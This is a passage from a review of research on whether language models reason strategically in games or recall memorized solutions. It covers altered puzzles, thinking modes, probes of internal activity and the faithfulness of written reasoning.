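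The models might also have drawn on their knowledge of poker. If the strongest ones won mainly by recognizing poker, their lead should be largest in games that resemble it. The researchers measured how far each game is from two simple, well-studied forms of poker. After they accounted for the five measures of complexity, this distance didn't predict how strongly a game reproduced the ranking of the models. Without that adjustment, the strongest models had a larger lead in games less like poker. Knowledge of poker therefore probably doesn't explain why some models beat others. It may still help all of them, since an advantage that every model shares wouldn't affect the ranking.

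### More thinking, and a known opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues also tested four models with low and high reasoning effort, using the same deals and opponents.

| Model | Chips gained per deal from high effort | 95% interval | Pairs of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
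| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |

All four estimates are positive, which suggests that thinking longer helps. But only the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly above zero, and it comes from just three games.

The experiment with known opponents is more informative. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games as computer programs. Other models then played against these programs, with or without the strategy in their prompt. Seeing the strategy improved their results by an average of 0.72 chips per deal.

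In five of these games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. On a scale where the worst response scores 0 and the best scores 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when it wasn't told the program's strategy and 1.02 when it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.71 to 1.01. (Scores slightly above 1 come from luck in the deals.) Llama 3.3 scored 0.53 in both cases, so it apparently didn't use the information in these games.

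This is some of the clearest evidence of strategic reasoning in the study. Both the game and the opponent were new. The opponent's strategy came from another model and was not necessarily an equilibrium, so a memorized rule for good play would not generally be the best response to it. The two stronger models used the description to find nearly optimal responses, though only in games small enough for the researchers to solve.

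The models' written reasoning gives weaker evidence. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how much the reasoning behind 9,778 moves dealt with the player's own cards, future play and the opponent. More reasoning about the player's own cards was correlated with higher winnings in games where those cards mattered most, and more planning was correlated with higher winnings in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such link. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model may write more about its cards when they decide the result. Neither correlation was statistically significant when the researchers used an earlier set of complexity measures.

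Thinking about the opponent didn't seem to help, perhaps because each match was a single deal against an unknown player, which gave a model almost no evidence about how that player behaved. Over many deals, a model might have learned that Llama 3.3 always calls with the queen and stopped bluffing against it.

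## Do reasoning-trained models overcome memorized answers?

Reasoning-trained models were among the best players of newly generated games, for which they had no memorized solution. A famous game with one payoff changed is a different challenge, because a model has probably memorized the answer to the original game, which is wrong for the changed version.

Take the altered Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, in which the temptation payoff is 3 instead of 6 and the other player cooperates 80% of the time. Cooperating earns 3.4 on average and defecting earns 2.8. A reasoning-trained model could respond in three ways:

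- **It works the problem out afresh.** It calculates 3.4 and 2.8 and cooperates, as it would in an unfamiliar game.
- **It starts from the remembered answer and corrects it.** It writes that defection is dominant, checks this against the payoffs, finds that 3 is less than 4, and changes its mind.
- **It slides back to the familiar version.** It notes that the temptation is 3, but later argues as though it were 6, or decides that the 3 must be a typo.

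These lead to different predictions:

| | Works it out afresh | Starts from memory and corrects | Slides back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does rewording the altered problem help? | No | Yes, if the model stops early | Yes |
| Does more reasoning help? | Yes, if the problem is hard | Yes | No, it hurts |
| What are the wrong answers? | Varied | Mostly the original answer, after short reasoning | Mostly the original answer, even when the model has noted the change |

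### Why scores of 99% and 34% can both be right

Two results reported earlier seem to conflict. Qwen3-32B identified the equilibria in 99% of the two-by-two games that Wang and colleagues used in *TMGBench*. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Qwen3.5-9B solved only 34% of random two-by-two games.

Difficulty with mixed equilibria can't fully explain Qwen3.5-9B's score of 34% on the random tables. Some of those tables require a mixed equilibrium, while in *TMGBench* a model only has to say that no pure one exists. But roughly two thirds of the random tables have a pure equilibrium, and the model must have failed on at least about half of these, even if all its correct answers were on them.

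The difference between the models can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen3-32B took both tests and did even worse on the random tables, where most of its answers were invalid.

The remaining explanation, room to reason, is probably the main one. On the random tables, models had to answer in JSON with no other text. In *TMGBench*, models such as gpt-4o-mini and Gemma 3 did far better with a chain-of-thought prompt than when they answered directly. The reasoning-trained models scored about the same with either prompt, probably because they reason before their visible answer in both cases.

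To isolate the cause, a researcher could give one model the same random tables twice, once allowing only JSON and once allowing free reasoning before the JSON. The researcher should report invalid answers separately and score tables with a pure equilibrium apart from the rest. If room to reason is the cause, scores should rise sharply on the tables with a pure equilibrium. If scores on the other tables stayed low, mixed strategies would be a separate weakness. If neither score rose, the model would be too weak for the task, and a larger model should do better under the same conditions. Adding famous games as bare numbers in the same format would show whether the model does better when it could remember the answer.

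### Famous puzzles made easy

Most tests of reasoning-trained models on altered problems use puzzles, not games. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make their answers obvious.

One puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same color. That requires the other two colors to reach zero together. At each meeting, the gap between the numbers of any two colors either stays the same or changes by 3, so two colors can reach zero together only if the gap between them starts as a multiple of 3. The gaps are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn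 maroon.

On the full set, o3's accuracy fell from 88% on the originals to 74% on the easy versions, o1's from 87% to 60%, DeepSeek R1's from 88% to 60%, and GPT-4o's from 75% to 20%. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also reworded the easy version, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams. The table shows accuracy on those 64.

| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
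|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |

All nine models did better when the easy version was reworded to hide its resemblance to the famous puzzle, so memory of the original must have caused some of the errors. The effect was smallest for o3 and R1, at 5 and 6 points, or only three or four puzzles. Rewording removed only part of the loss for o1 and R1, perhaps because a model can still recognize the chameleon puzzle when football fans replace the chameleons.

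Malek and colleagues also read the models' solutions. Of o1's 97 solutions to the easy puzzles, 38 used assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. In 22 of those, o1 gave nearly the whole original solution and got the easy puzzle wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 20 times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking 14 times, so reasoning models weren't clearly better at avoiding this error.

The chameleon puzzle is a milder case. o1 set up the divisibility argument from the original puzzle, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and answered yes. The answer is right, but the argument is incomplete, because removing one obstacle doesn't prove that the outcome is possible, and o1 didn't give the simple pairing that does. o1 seems to have started from a remembered solution and adjusted it.

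### The same model with thinking on and off

Differences between o3 and GPT-4o could have causes other than reasoning training. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by testing the same model with its thinking mode on and off, or a reasoning model against the model it was built from. They used 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered competition problems, 34 of them from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the models could write out their work even with thinking off.

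| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | AIME, off | AIME, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 (off) and R1 (on) | 54% | 51% | 46% | 40% |

Thinking never helped these models, and it made the Qwen3 models much worse. Among the other pairs, QwQ-32B was an exception, scoring 38% on the puzzles compared with 30% for the model it was built from.

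In one puzzle, the researchers changed Fibonacci's famous rabbit problem by making the first pair permanently infertile. A model answering without thinking said that the population never grows. A reasoning model read "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the usual Fibonacci numbers. This kind of error seems to be common. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B took account of the altered conditions early in its reasoning in 96% of its puzzle answers, according to an AI judge, but it gave the right final answer in only 37%.

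Jang and colleagues then cut Qwen3-32B's thinking short and made it answer.

| Limit on thinking | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No limit | 30% | 73% |

The altered problems may be easier, which would explain why the model could solve them with little thinking, but not why it did worse with more. We would expect that decline if the model returns to the memorized solution as it reasons. In wrong answers, the reasoning also became more like the original problem's solution as it went on.

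The models may be correcting what looks like a typo, which users often want. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B that the AIME problems contained no errors, its score rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording, so typo correction can explain part of the problem.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found larger drops in accuracy in *Recitation over Reasoning*, which used 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, each with an original and an altered version. In one pair, the original problem is to find when two cars driving toward each other will meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. DeepSeek R1 fell from 86% on the originals to 23% on the altered problems, and o1 fell from 86% to 30%. Thinking made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25% on the altered problems with thinking and 27% without. Telling the models to take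 the text literally raised o1 to 41% but R1 only to 26%. About a fifth of the altered problems have no solution, so the test partly measures whether a model will reject a question. Only five pairs involve game theory, too few to draw conclusions about strategic play.

The three studies differ on whether reasoning-trained models do better than, the same as or worse than other models on altered problems. The comparison with reasoning turned on and off is the most informative because it changes the least, and it shows that the effect depends on the model. Results for games are also mixed. In the reversed Rock-Paper-Scissors game, thinking mode helped one Claude model and hurt another. More reasoning seemed to help in the new card games of *GENSTRAT*, which had no familiar solution for a model to revert to.

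### Which failures persist in 2026?

The clearest recent results come from models that weren't using their thinking modes. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

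Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 85% on the original riddles and 51% on the altered ones. The 100 people tested did better on the altered riddles, averaging 81%, compared with 51% on the originals. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. These errors are directly linked to memory, because the better a model could complete a riddle's text from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

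Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception. It got 91% correct overall and had the smallest drop. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model had extended thinking enabled, but they left the Gemini models on their default settings, which may have allowed some hidden reasoning. If so, it didn't help the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one of the two largest drops.

Another test used the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. The textbook answer is to switch to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. Across the paper's classic and altered probability problems, the weakest models were those without an active chain of thought.

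Written reasoning may help a model correct a first answer without removing its influence. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), a study of questions about the effects of policies, found that asking for a chain of thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17, but only by about 5 when the true result was counter-intuitive. The paper suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and that later steps only partly overcome it. In this case, the first answer seems to come from general intuition rather than memorization. How often researchers had cited a result didn't predict whether models got it right.

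None of these studies tests the thinking modes of the models released in autumn 2026, so we don't know how often those models revert to memorized answers.

### A bargaining game with a new reason to refuse

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) applied the same idea to games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so a responder who only wants points should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so one who only wants points should reject any offer below 40.

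Twelve open models responded to a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one, a small model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. It rejected offers of 37 or less over 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is closer to how people usually play than to the best play under the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B, also with thinking off, accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting.

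Qwen3-32B also seemed to have memorized the standard argument for defecting in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When the payoffs made cooperation dominant in every round, it cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of tenth rounds.

The R1-trained model behaved as though it had worked out the altered ultimatum game from scratch. But it was the only reasoning-trained model in the study, and it differed from the others in more than its training. Bin Tareaf could have made a better comparison by running the Qwen3 models with thinking on. The responder's decision is also easy, since it requires comparing two numbers without predicting what anyone will do.

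### Deriving a move and adapting to an opponent

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared six models with people in two games that do involve an opponent. They conclude that reasoning models do well when they can derive the best move but struggle when they have to adapt.

o1 and DeepSeek R1 never cooperated in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which has been offered as evidence that they derived the right move. But defecting is also the textbook answer, so this result can't distinguish reasoning from recall. Describing the same game as one with a 0% chance of another round barely changed their play, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rose from 38% to 100%. This consistency doesn't show that o1 and R1 were reasoning either, because a model that always recited "defect" would be just as consistent.

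With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least about 54%. When that chance was 75%, o1 still defected in 96% of rounds and R1 in 99%. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so defecting wasn't necessarily a mistake, but their play gives no sign that they took the chance of another round into account.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, rock's win over scissors was worth more than the other wins, so players in equilibrium choose paper half the time. The models chose the three moves about equally often. But the prompt didn't state the payoffs, so the models could learn them only from the results of earlier rounds. Their equal choices are therefore weaker evidence that they recited the textbook answer than they would be if the prompt had included a payoff table.

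The researchers also had the models play two scripted opponents, each of which followed its rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss:

- The **repeater** plays the same move again after a win. After a loss, it plays the move that beats its own last move.
- The **switcher** plays the same move again after a loss. After a win, it plays the move that its own last move beats.

The table shows the average lead in points after 50 rounds.

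| Player | Against the repeater | Against the switcher |
|---|---|---|
| People | +6 | +25 |
| GPT-4o | +36 | −23 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −9 | −15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +3 | −7 |
| o1 | +24 | −8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +15 | −53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | +18 | +13 |

A single habit could produce much of this pattern. After a loss, many models mostly played the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. Suppose the opponent has just won with paper against rock, so the model plays scissors. This beats the repeater, which plays paper again, but loses to the switcher, which plays rock. The model then plays paper to beat rock and loses again, because the switcher now plays scissors. A player who noticed this could break the cycle by copying the switcher's winning move. The models kept their habit against both opponents, whereas people adjusted.

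It is less clear whether reasoning-trained models are worse at adapting. Each score is an average of only three games, and a model playing at random would usually have an average margin of about 7 rounds or less either way. R1 won 20 fewer rounds than the switcher, which can't reasonably be luck, but o1 won only 6 fewer, about the same as GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking did best of all the models against the switcher. The stronger models in *GENSTRAT* responded almost perfectly when told an opponent's strategy, so the hard part may be working out the strategy from past moves.

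### Measuring depth of reasoning

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many steps ahead models think about other players. They tested 22 models on 13 one-round games and ran each game 30 times.

Their method assigns players to levels. A level-0 player chooses at random. A player at level *k* assumes that others are at lower levels and works out the average payoff *U* of each action against them. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

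exp(*γkU*),

where *γ* measures how strongly payoffs affect choices in that game. Players at higher levels therefore think further ahead and make fewer random errors. The researchers find the average level, *τ*, that best fits a model's choices. The table shows *τ* for one version of each type of game. In a mixed-motive game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have reasons both to cooperate and to defect.

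| Type of game | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cooperation | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Mixed-motive | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| One player moves first | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Coordination with an unknown type of partner | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Signaling | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

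The reasoning-trained models o1, o3-mini and R1 came first or tied for first in most of the 13 games, but none of them led in every game. R1 scored much higher than V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, in three of six games and no higher in the other three. The benefit of reasoning training seems to depend on the type of game.

However, the scores don't always measure depth of reasoning. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every level above 0 favors defection, so a model that recites "defect" gets a high score. A model that always cooperates scores no higher than one that chooses at random, because no level in the formula favors cooperation. That may be why o1, which had the highest score in the competitive game, scored only 0.1 in the mixed-motive one. A small Granite model with 3 billion parameters had the highest score in that game, 3.9, but it may just have defected more consistently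 than the others.

Asking the other models for a chain of thought had mixed effects. It raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 1.1 to 4.3 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in the cooperation game. Jia and colleagues find that the prompt mostly helped models that started with low scores. They didn't pair familiar games with altered versions, so we can't tell from their study whether high-scoring models worked out their moves or remembered them.

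## What do written reasoning and internal activity reveal?

A model can reach the same move by recall or by calculation. Altered and newly generated games help to separate the two, but a researcher who sees only the model's choices still has to guess how it reached them. The reasoning a model writes before it answers and its internal activity as it processes the text can provide further evidence.

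### Similar choices from different rules

Suppose a Rock-Paper-Scissors player always copies the opponent's last move, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The copier will then play each move as often as the opponent does. Only the order of the moves distinguishes the copier from a player who chooses at random with those probabilities.

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such players to separate three abilities: matching how often a player makes each move, recognizing its strategy, and carrying out its rule. Some of these programs drew moves from fixed probabilities. Others copied the opponent's last move, or played the move that beats it or the one that loses to it. Language models read up to 1,000 rounds and picked each player's strategy from a list. In a second experiment, the models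 also continued the game for another 1,000 rounds.

The three abilities did not always occur together. The models misidentified 282 strategies but still gave almost exactly the right frequencies for 42% of them. The table shows how four models did in the second experiment. For the last two columns, the researchers gave the models the true history and asked only for the rule-follower's next move, so that earlier mistakes couldn't add up. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

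| Model | Named both players correctly | Next move correct | Next move correct when it had identified the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking off | 18% | 53% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking on | 78% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 26% | 54% | 70% |

With thinking off, DeepSeek got a third of the moves wrong even when it had identified the rule, which takes one step to apply. With thinking on, it made few errors. It followed rules less accurately when they depended on the last two rounds, although it still recognized the players.

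More evidence didn't help the models. GPT-4.1 identified 70% of the rule-following players from 100 rounds but only 42% from 1,000. A simple statistical program identified every player in both cases.

These tasks test whether a model can imitate a player, which is different from choosing good moves. Judging equilibrium play by how often a model makes each move has the same problem. In matching pennies, the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested chose each side about half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but they did it by switching back and forth. In some games, both players chose each side exactly half the time, yet one of them won every round.

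### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text so far into long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates a quantity from those numbers, such as how often the opponent has defected. Researchers train it on games in which they know the right value and test it on other games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself, so its success would tell us little about the model.

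A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's internal activity, but the model may not be using it. To find out whether that activity causes the model's choice, researchers must intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the choice changes too.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used both methods on small models they trained to play tic-tac-toe. Their probes perfectly distinguished boards that can occur in a real game from boards that can't, but the models still responded to the impossible boards with ordinary moves. That may be a reasonable response to a request for a move, but the result shows that a probe can find information that has no visible effect on play.

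The probes also did not detect what training had changed. Training raised the share of the time that models found the best move from at most 8% to between 27% and 76%, but the probes recovered facts about the board, such as whether a player had to block, about equally well before and after.

Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. While the model processed one board in a pair, they replaced some of its internal activity with activity from when it processed the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. Activity from an unrelated board changed the move in only 12 cases, and replacements at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The late activity therefore determines the move. But layer 25 is so close to the output that the replacement may have copied a finished decision, so the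 experiment doesn't show whether the model had calculated or remembered the move.

### From observations to beliefs to actions

Sobotka and colleagues applied these methods to games with opponents. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-by-two games, a three-player poker game, and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the two-by-two games, the payoffs were random and the opponent chose action A with a fixed probability that the model wasn't told. The model saw the payoffs and the earlier rounds, and had to reply with a single letter.

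The researchers used a linear probe to read the model's estimate of its opponent from its internal activity just before it answered. They call this estimate its internal belief. They also asked the model to state its estimate in words, which gave its verbal belief. They compared both beliefs with the truth and checked whether the model's action was the best response.

The internal beliefs were more accurate than the verbal ones for four of the five quantities tested. The exception was the secret word in the word game, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

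The result most relevant to recall is that a probe of the model's internal activity could estimate the equilibrium of a random zero-sum game better than chance before any rounds had been played. An equally simple predictor given only the raw payoffs could not, so the model must have done some of the calculation itself.

The models failed to form the right beliefs from their observations when doing so required combining several steps. In the easiest version, the prompt described two possible types of opponent. For example, one type might choose A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each time the opponent chooses A, the odds of the second type should rise by a factor of 63/28, or 2.25. Each B should raise the odds of the first type by a factor of 72/37, or about 1.9. Probes of the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time.

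Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different habits in red and blue rounds. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, did better on this version than on the easier one, so the evidence in it wasn't necessarily weaker.

The beliefs also became less responsive as a game went on. By round 10 of the two-by-two games, the correlation between changes in internal belief and the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. The models still moved their estimates in the right direction on average, but by too little.

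The link from beliefs to actions was also weak. Sobotka and colleagues report that in about 95% of games, a player who chose the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model did. This figure overstates how badly the models played, because the researchers scored each model on its probabilities for both actions. A model that gave the better action a 90% chance would still count as one that could have earned more.

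On another of their measures, which is more informative, choosing at random scores 0 and always choosing the best response scores 100%. Llama scored 34%, which a player would get by choosing the better action about two thirds of the time.

Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. They often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but much less when it was labeled B. When the researchers changed the order of the options, the models still preferred A.

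The researchers also pushed the internal activity toward a different belief about the opponent. This moved the models' play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the belief that the probe reads has some influence on the choice. The weak effect could mean that the models make poor use of an accurate belief, or that their choices depend mainly on other activity that the probe doesn't capture.

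Stating the internal belief in the prompt affected the models' choices much more, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs. So even when a belief clearly influenced their choices, the models had trouble choosing the best action given that belief.

In the hardest version, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, but this may reflect only how the scoring program broke ties. The two types of opponent had different payoff tables, and a model had to work out each type's equilibrium to tell them apart. If the opponents played those equilibria, as the task implies, their mix of actions gave the model's two actions the same expected payoff, so both were best responses. Although probes were often close to chance, the result may therefore not be a case of good play without a good belief.

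The games had no textbook answer, so these failures look more like weak or biased calculation by models that couldn't write out their reasoning than like recitation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly lost the preference for one letter when they reasoned first. GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason first, could have raised its payoff by acting on its own stated beliefs in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. Sobotka and colleagues don't report this comparison for the two reasoning models.

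### What changes as a model writes

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a model's choice through its reasoning, sentence by sentence. The model, which had 14 billion parameters and was trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, played 50 games of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each of five scripted opponents. The prompt left out the game's name but kept the standard payoffs and the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". It also showed the last ten rounds and stated a 70% chance of another round.

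After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers interrupted it and asked it two multiple-choice questions, about what kind of opponent it was facing and what it would do. The table compares the model's answers before it wrote anything with its answers at the end. Tit-for-tat copies the model's last move, and the grim opponent cooperates until the model defects, and then always defects.

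| Opponent | Identified opponent, before | After | Probability of best action, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The reasoning clearly changed the model's choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues emphasize that it usually led to better play, but much of the improvement came from a general shift toward defection. Defecting is the best response to three of the four opponents, while cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat. During the reasoning, the model's chance of defecting rose from 27% to 34% against all four opponents to 83% to 94% against the first three and 65% against tit-for-tat. A model whose reasoning led it to the textbook answer of defection would change in much the same way,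 though the lower figure for tit-for-tat suggests that the opponent also mattered.

The shift lost the model points against tit-for-tat. Once both players are defecting, continuing to defect earns an average of 3.3 points over the rest of the game. Returning to cooperation earns nothing in the next round but 7 points in total, because tit-for-tat then cooperates too. The model often mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. This isn't always a reasoning error, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the record the model could see is the same for both opponents.

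The model tracked the history. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, it repeated the prompt for ten sentences. Its estimate of the opponent began to improve when it wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round, and settled around sentence 34. About five sentences later, its probability of defecting rose sharply. Across all the games, changes in the estimate tended to come before changes in the planned action. This order is consistent with the estimate shaping the planned action, but doesn't prove that it does.

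The study provides much less evidence about payoffs. The model usually calculated expected payoffs in its reasoning, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues used only one payoff table and had no probe for payoffs, so we can't tell whether different payoffs would have changed what the model did.

### Can we trust a model's account of its choice?

A model's written reasoning can affect its choice without fully or accurately explaining it. The clearest evidence of an effect comes from comparing the same model with and without written reasoning. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly and almost always defected when it reasoned step by step. But the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so the model may have repeated this in its reasoning instead of working it out.

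Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite earlier research in which reasoning models settled on an answer early and the rest of their written reasoning made little difference. In their own games, the planned action typically didn't settle until 98% of the way through. How much the written reasoning matters may therefore depend on the task.

The researchers also deleted individual sentences from the written reasoning to see which ones mattered. Deleting a sentence sometimes greatly changed how the model predicted later sentences, which shows that parts of the text depend on each other. But the researchers kept the later sentences fixed and didn't measure the effect on the final move. A more direct test would change a sentence, such as one stating a payoff, and let the model continue from there to a decision.

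There is better evidence that the model's written reasoning is incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that lists the 20 words a model's internal activity is closest to producing at each point in the text. In one game, "exploit" was listed 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Words such as "vulnerable", "naive" and "sucker" were listed in many rounds, and in 97% of those rounds the model never wrote any of them. The researchers suggest that these unwritten ideas inform the decision, but they didn't remove the ideas to see whether the choice changed. Also, with 20 words listed at every point in a long text, a word has many chances to appear.

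A model can recognize a game without naming it, as GPT-5.4 probably did in Rada and Lisý's disguised versions of tic-tac-toe, so written reasoning that never mentions a known game may still depend on recall. A convincing explanation can also come from memory. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* quotes a model that accepts a lower payoff now because cooperation might lead to "a longer-term cooperative relationship". This argument is sensible, but it is also the standard textbook one, and the paper acknowledges that its models have learned a great deal about research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

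Written reasoning is most useful when we can check it against something else. If a model correctly calculates an expected payoff from numbers it has never seen, it did perform the calculation, even if its written reasoning leaves out other influences on its move. But the calculation may not have determined the move. In Foster's matching pennies experiment, models calculated the right probabilities but then wrote arguments for a single action.

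### Has anyone found a remembered game inside a model?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined Llama-3-8B, which almost always defected when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated much more when the prompt left the name out. To follow the decision through the model, they estimated what it would answer if it stopped after each layer.

After a history of mutual defection, the model favored defecting through the first three quarters of its layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% near the end, but the last layer reduced it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B, the probability rose similarly to 97% and fell only to 82%.

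This late rise depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and disappeared when the researchers replaced them with "Circle" and "Square". Removing the game's name hardly affected the rise, even though the name had a large effect on the smaller model's choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that Llama-3-8B defected because it recognized the named game. Its choices support that conclusion, but the researchers didn't find this recognition in its internal activity. They may have missed it because they measured that activity with different prompts from those used in the games.

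They could also move the probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to 93% by fixing the strength of one pattern of activity at a single layer. This shows that the pattern can control the choice, but it is less clear what the pattern represents. When they repeated their search with new prompts, they found a different pattern, and fixing it in the same way had little effect.

Bin Tareaf tested recognition more simply, by asking models in a separate conversation whether they could name the game from its instructions. This test can show that a model can recognize a game, but not that it does so while playing or that recognizing the game affects its move.

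A limited search of recent preprints found no study that locates the recognition of a named game inside a model and shows that this recognition causes the model's move. Researchers could test this by giving a model a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs make cooperation dominant. If the model defected, they could replace the internal activity that carries the name with activity from an unnamed version, without changing the payoffs. If the model then cooperated, that would show that the name had triggered the wrong answer. Replacing the activity that carries the payoffs would show whether the model was also using them.

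## What must be shown before a model is credited with strategic reasoning?

A model may fail a changed version of a famous game despite being able to reason about it, or pass without reasoning at all. Before crediting a model with strategic reasoning, a researcher therefore has to rule out other explanations for its score and decide how much evidence is enough.

### Adding in base nine

Tests that change the payoffs of a famous game follow the design of *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). That paper took eleven tasks, including addition, programming and chess openings, and changed a rule that people normally take for granted in each, but kept the general method for solving it the same.

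In one test, GPT-4 and three other models of that time had to add two-digit numbers in base nine. In base nine, 35 + 27 is 63, because 5 + 7 makes one nine and three ones, so we write 3 and carry 1. A model that has learned how carrying works can do this in any base, while one that knows only base-ten sums will answer 62.

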